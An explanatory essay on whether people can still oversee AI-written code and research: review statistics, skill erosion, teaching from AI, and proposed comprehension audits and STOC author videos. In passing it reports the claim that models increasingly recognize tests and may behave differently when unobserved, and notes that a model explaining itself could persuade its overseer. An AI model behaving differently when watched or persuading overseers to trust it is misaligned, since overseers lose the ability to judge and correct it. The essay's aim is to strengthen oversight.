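| No detected AI use | 78% of 17,417 | 79% of 35,446 |
| Detected AI use | None found | 72% of 5,800 |
| From very high-volume accounts | 48% of 745 | 24% of 5,760 |

People still review most ordinary changes, but by these figures the share of all accepted changes that nobody else reviewed rose from 23% to 28%. The whole increase came from high-volume accounts, which each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. The set of projects also grew between the two dates, and among projects active throughout, the review rate for high-volume accounts fell less, to around 40%.

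Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per line. In early 2024, they left about four comments per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 46% of that level for changes without detected AI use and 36% for changes with it. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of reduced attention, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers are writing about as many comments as before on far more code. If contributors submit 2.8 times as much code and the number of comments stays the same, the rate falls to about 35%. This comparison is rough because the two measurements cover different groups of people.

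Some of the decline may also be harmless. Automatically generated files add to the line count, and good code gives reviewers less to comment on. The detection method misses AI tools that leave no trace, which may be why the comment rate also fell for changes that appeared AI-free.

### What AI developers report about their own review

Bodkin and colleagues support their case with remarks from people at the leading AI companies, including an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". In Anthropic's original, the preceding sentence describes days when everything works and the employee feels that "nothing I do matters", because the automation is better and faster. The full passage is about morale as much as review. It also suggests that a loss of understanding can go unnoticed until something breaks.

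Anthropic writes that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it. It expects this would happen once AI-written code is as good as human code and people stop writing code themselves. Many of its staff believe the two kinds of code are already about equal in quality.

Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, goes further in his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), writing that people in the field are "losing the ability and the will" to take real responsibility for research that models largely carry out. His main argument, though, is that models increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so tests reveal less about how they would behave unobserved. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote on X that staff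 have "no choice but to ask another astra" to read a model's output, Astra being OpenAI's GPT-6 model. According to roon, people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

These are the impressions of a few people, none of whom measured anything. The companies publish some measurements, but not of what their staff understand. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. A person supervises the work Claude leads and approves the result, but the definition of "led" doesn't require that person to understand it.

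Anthropic also reports that its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less over the past year. In the six months to May 2026, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose from about 26% to 76%. An AI judge counts a session as a success if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. But corrections become rarer both when the model makes fewer mistakes and when people notice fewer of them. Suppose Claude makes a mistake in 40 of 100 sessions, and engineers notice three quarters of these and so make 30 corrections. If Claude later makes a mistake in only 30 of 100 sessions and engineers notice half, they make 15 corrections, which is half as many as before, although mistakes have fallen by only a quarter.

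AI can also do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed code change. When the company tested the tool on past code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its chatbot's website. So AI review can catch bugs that engineers missed. Before replacing its human reviewers, a company would also need to know how many of the bugs they catch would get past the tool, which this test didn't measure.

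A software developer's blog post, *the final bottleneck*, argues that whenever a machine writes code, a machine should also review it, so that people see only what has passed the strictest automated check. People then have less code to read, but the remaining mistakes are ones the best available model missed. The post also describes the cruder solution of accepting less code. One open-source project automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors.

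### Losing skill by relying on AI

An overseer with enough time may still lack practice. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because people's skills fade when they stop using them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add that the user of an AI agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe. Developers mostly measure agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, so a design that makes oversight harder can still score well.

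In 2026, Shen and Tamkin tested how using AI affects learning, in randomized experiments with software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI impaired the developers' conceptual understanding and their ability to read and debug code, "without delivering significant efficiency gains on average". Because AI use was randomly assigned, the result is unlikely to be due to weaker developers choosing to rely on it. Reading and debugging are also the skills that a reviewer of AI-written code needs most.

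The experiments concern people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced programmers lose skills they already have. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help can improve people's immediate work while their later unaided performance stays flat or gets worse, but the results vary widely with the design of the interaction. The paper also cautions that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning on a large scale. The experiments that test unaided ability involve few people, and companies' usage data, which cover huge numbers of people, don't record what anyone can do without AI.

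The most direct evidence that experts lose skill comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some use software that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland that had introduced such software. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the details. The researchers counted only colonoscopies performed without AI, in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after:

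| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Colonoscopies that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

At those rates, the doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true drop could be small or very large. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

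However, the study was not randomized, so doctors may have seen different kinds of patients after the software arrived, or detection may vary with the season. Each period lasted only three months, and all the centers were in one country. The review's search found no other study that directly tested whether clinicians become worse at working without AI after using it routinely.

It's also unclear what changed in the doctors. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* mentions altered focus or gaze patterns as a possible but unproven cause. A doctor who has become used to alerts may look less carefully without them, even if she can still recognize an adenoma just as well. If so, her detection rate should recover after a few weeks without the software. If she has lost the ability to recognize adenomas, she would need retraining. Tracking the same doctors'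 detection rates over several months without AI would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Teaching people what the model knows

A model that knows more than its overseer can also teach her, so relying on AI doesn't have to make people worse. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered chess by playing against itself. Because it learned without human supervision, it could discover ideas that people had not. The researchers developed a method for extracting new chess concepts from AlphaZero, then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept. All four got better at solving such positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero probably has some knowledge that was new to people but that they can learn.

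Four people are enough to show that such learning is possible, but too few to estimate how much people typically gain. People can also improve on a series of puzzles by getting used to the exercise. A control group that practiced on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's concepts would show how much of the gain was due to the concepts.

Chess is also unusually well suited to this kind of teaching. AlphaZero wins its games, so a student has good reason to trust its ideas before she understands them. An annotator who learns about drug doses from a chatbot has no such record. And grandmasters have spent most of their lives on chess, while most annotators would start with much less expertise in their subject.

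A 2025 proposal would have language models explain themselves to their users in conversation. Unlike a set of chess positions, a conversation lets the user ask questions and lets the model adapt its explanation to what she already knows. But it also gives the model more opportunity to persuade her. A model that learned the older painkiller limit would teach her that limit, and she would then approve its answers more confidently.

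A test of such teaching should therefore have the overseer judge new answers on her own, including some the model got wrong, and score her judgments against an answer key from a source other than the model. Suppose that before the lessons she accepts 70% of the model's right answers and rejects 50% of its wrong ones. If afterwards she accepts 90% of the right answers but rejects only 30% of the wrong ones, she has mostly learned to agree with the model. Her overall accuracy would still have gone up on a set where the model is usually right.

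### How a comprehension audit works

A developer could also require people to show that they understand AI-written work before relying on it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for this purpose, aimed at companies that use AI to build more advanced AI. Ordinary AI audits examine a system or a company's procedures, but a comprehension audit examines the people who approved the work. It has five main steps:

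1. Independent auditors, embedded in the company, follow its research and choose a contribution to examine. This is a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as an experiment or a new training method, and it may include the output of hundreds of AI agents. The auditors choose some contributions at random, and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a fall in review comments.
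2. The auditors study the code, results and records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that the team has little time to prepare.
3. The team explains its work and answers follow-up questions, for about 90 minutes at most. Team members may use software to find and display files, but they can't use AI to analyze the work or write answers. Different people can answer different questions, as long as somebody understands each important part.
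4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. They grade what people understood when they approved the work, so anyone who learned an answer later has to say so.
5. After a failure, the company stops developing the contribution and pauses the release of any system that depends on it, until the team shows that it has closed the gap. Repeated failures can cost a department its permission to release anything. The team can appeal, but the pause normally stays in force while it does.

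The standard depends on the type of question:

| Depth required | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves, and how the team reached its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited understanding | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behavior |

For the last category, nobody has to know more than the field does. No team could pass without this exemption, because researchers don't fully understand how large models work. But the exemption means the audit mostly leaves out what a model has learned, which is likely to include things its overseers don't know.

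Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and they edited. In the first, a team has built a tool that tries many training setups and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team lead says the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When an auditor asks where this happens in the code, a colleague finds that the program instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could therefore win, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, even though it described the overall design well and somebody had reviewed every change.

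In the second case, an engineer got a strange test result, ran the test again, and reported only the second result. She can explain what she did and which causes she considered, but she can't justify leaving out the first run. Her team passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because the audit fails people for not understanding their work, not for errors of scientific judgment. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee that the work is right, since a team that built a medical chatbot around the older painkiller limit could explain every decision and pass.

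### How many audits a company would need

Auditors can examine only a sample of the work. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, the probability that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Random sampling can therefore reveal that a company has widely lost track of its own research, but it will probably miss the one team that doesn't understand a critical component, so the proposal also lets auditors select work that looks risky.

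The formula uses the share of contributions that would fail an audit, which may be smaller than the share that people don't understand. If teams have a serious gap in their understanding of a quarter of contributions, but answer well enough in the meeting to pass the audit for half of those, the failure rate is 12.5%, and the auditors need 35 audits instead of 17.

Bodkin and colleagues estimate how much work a trial with 22 audits would take, enough for a 90% chance of finding a failure if one contribution in ten would fail. Two auditors would work full-time for about three months. That is roughly 1,000 hours between them, or about 45 hours per audit. The company's own staff would spend about 150 hours in total. These figures exclude the auditors' initial training, which would take about two weeks, and the work of giving them access to internal systems.

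For a large AI company, the hours are a small expense, but a delayed release could cost far more. The company therefore has a reason to want lenient auditors, and auditors who depend on it for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that the company shouldn't choose its own auditors and that a separate board should supervise them.

### Other ways to require understanding

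Earlier in 2026, before the audit proposal, Lin, Ge and colleagues proposed a minimum level of human understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. As Bodkin and colleagues describe it, human understanding declines as automation increases, and once it falls below the threshold, oversight becomes an empty formality. Organizations would periodically test people without AI help and take corrective action if they fell short.

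Comprehension audits turn this principle into a procedure with examiners, grades and consequences. Neither proposal establishes where the threshold should be. One could estimate it by planting known faults in AI-written work and measuring how well people with different test scores find them. If people who barely pass find no more faults than people who fail, the threshold is wrong or the test measures the wrong thing.

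STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already adopted a simpler requirement, that every submission to its 2027 meeting include a video in which an author explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the reason is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Authors of such papers probably couldn't answer basic questions about them at the conference.

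According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

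The video is a weaker test than an oral examination. An author can record it as often as she likes and read out an explanation that AI wrote. Nobody asks her a follow-up question, and a follow-up question exposed the gap in the fictional case of the training tool. A computer can sometimes check whether a proof is correct, but that doesn't show whether the author understands it. The rule could also punish a researcher who understands her work but explains it badly, whereas comprehension auditors should make allowances for anxiety, disability and limited fluency in the language.

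Videos have the advantage of working on a large scale. STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. If one committee member watched each video, the 99 members would spend about seven hours each. Auditing every paper at 45 hours each would take about 75,000 hours. Making the videos also takes authors time. Huiberts writes in *The STOC Video* that she spends half a week on a polished video, though STOC doesn't ask for polish.

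### Rehearsed answers and missing results

A team could still cram for a comprehension audit by studying its own code the night before. The short notice and follow-up questions should make this harder, and the auditors also look for records made during the work that show what people understood. Someone who crams does end up understanding the code better, but she approved the work before she understood it, and she may do the same with the next contribution once the auditors have left.

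Audits might improve oversight even when they find no failures. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's output more and relied on it less. The effect could fade if audits are rare or if teams learn that nearly everyone passes. The proposal protects individuals from punishment for failing an audit, which should make them more honest but may give them less reason to prepare.

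Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a leading AI company, so there is no evidence on whether they prevent accidents or even measure understanding reliably. STOC's rule is also too new to have results. The conference calls its policies experiments, and its *Call for Papers* schedules author notifications for February 1, 2027.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot in which failures have no binding consequences. Two auditors would grade each contribution separately, and one criterion for the pilot's success is that they agree at least 90% of the time. But agreement shows only that the auditors apply the same standard. The researchers concede that if the pilot finds few gaps, they couldn't tell whether the staff understand their work or the audit missed the gaps.

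Auditors could test this by also examining people they know had no part in a contribution. They could give these people two days with the code and an AI assistant, then question them and have colleagues grade the answers without knowing who gave them. If these people passed about as often as the real contributors, a pass would show only that someone had prepared for the meeting.
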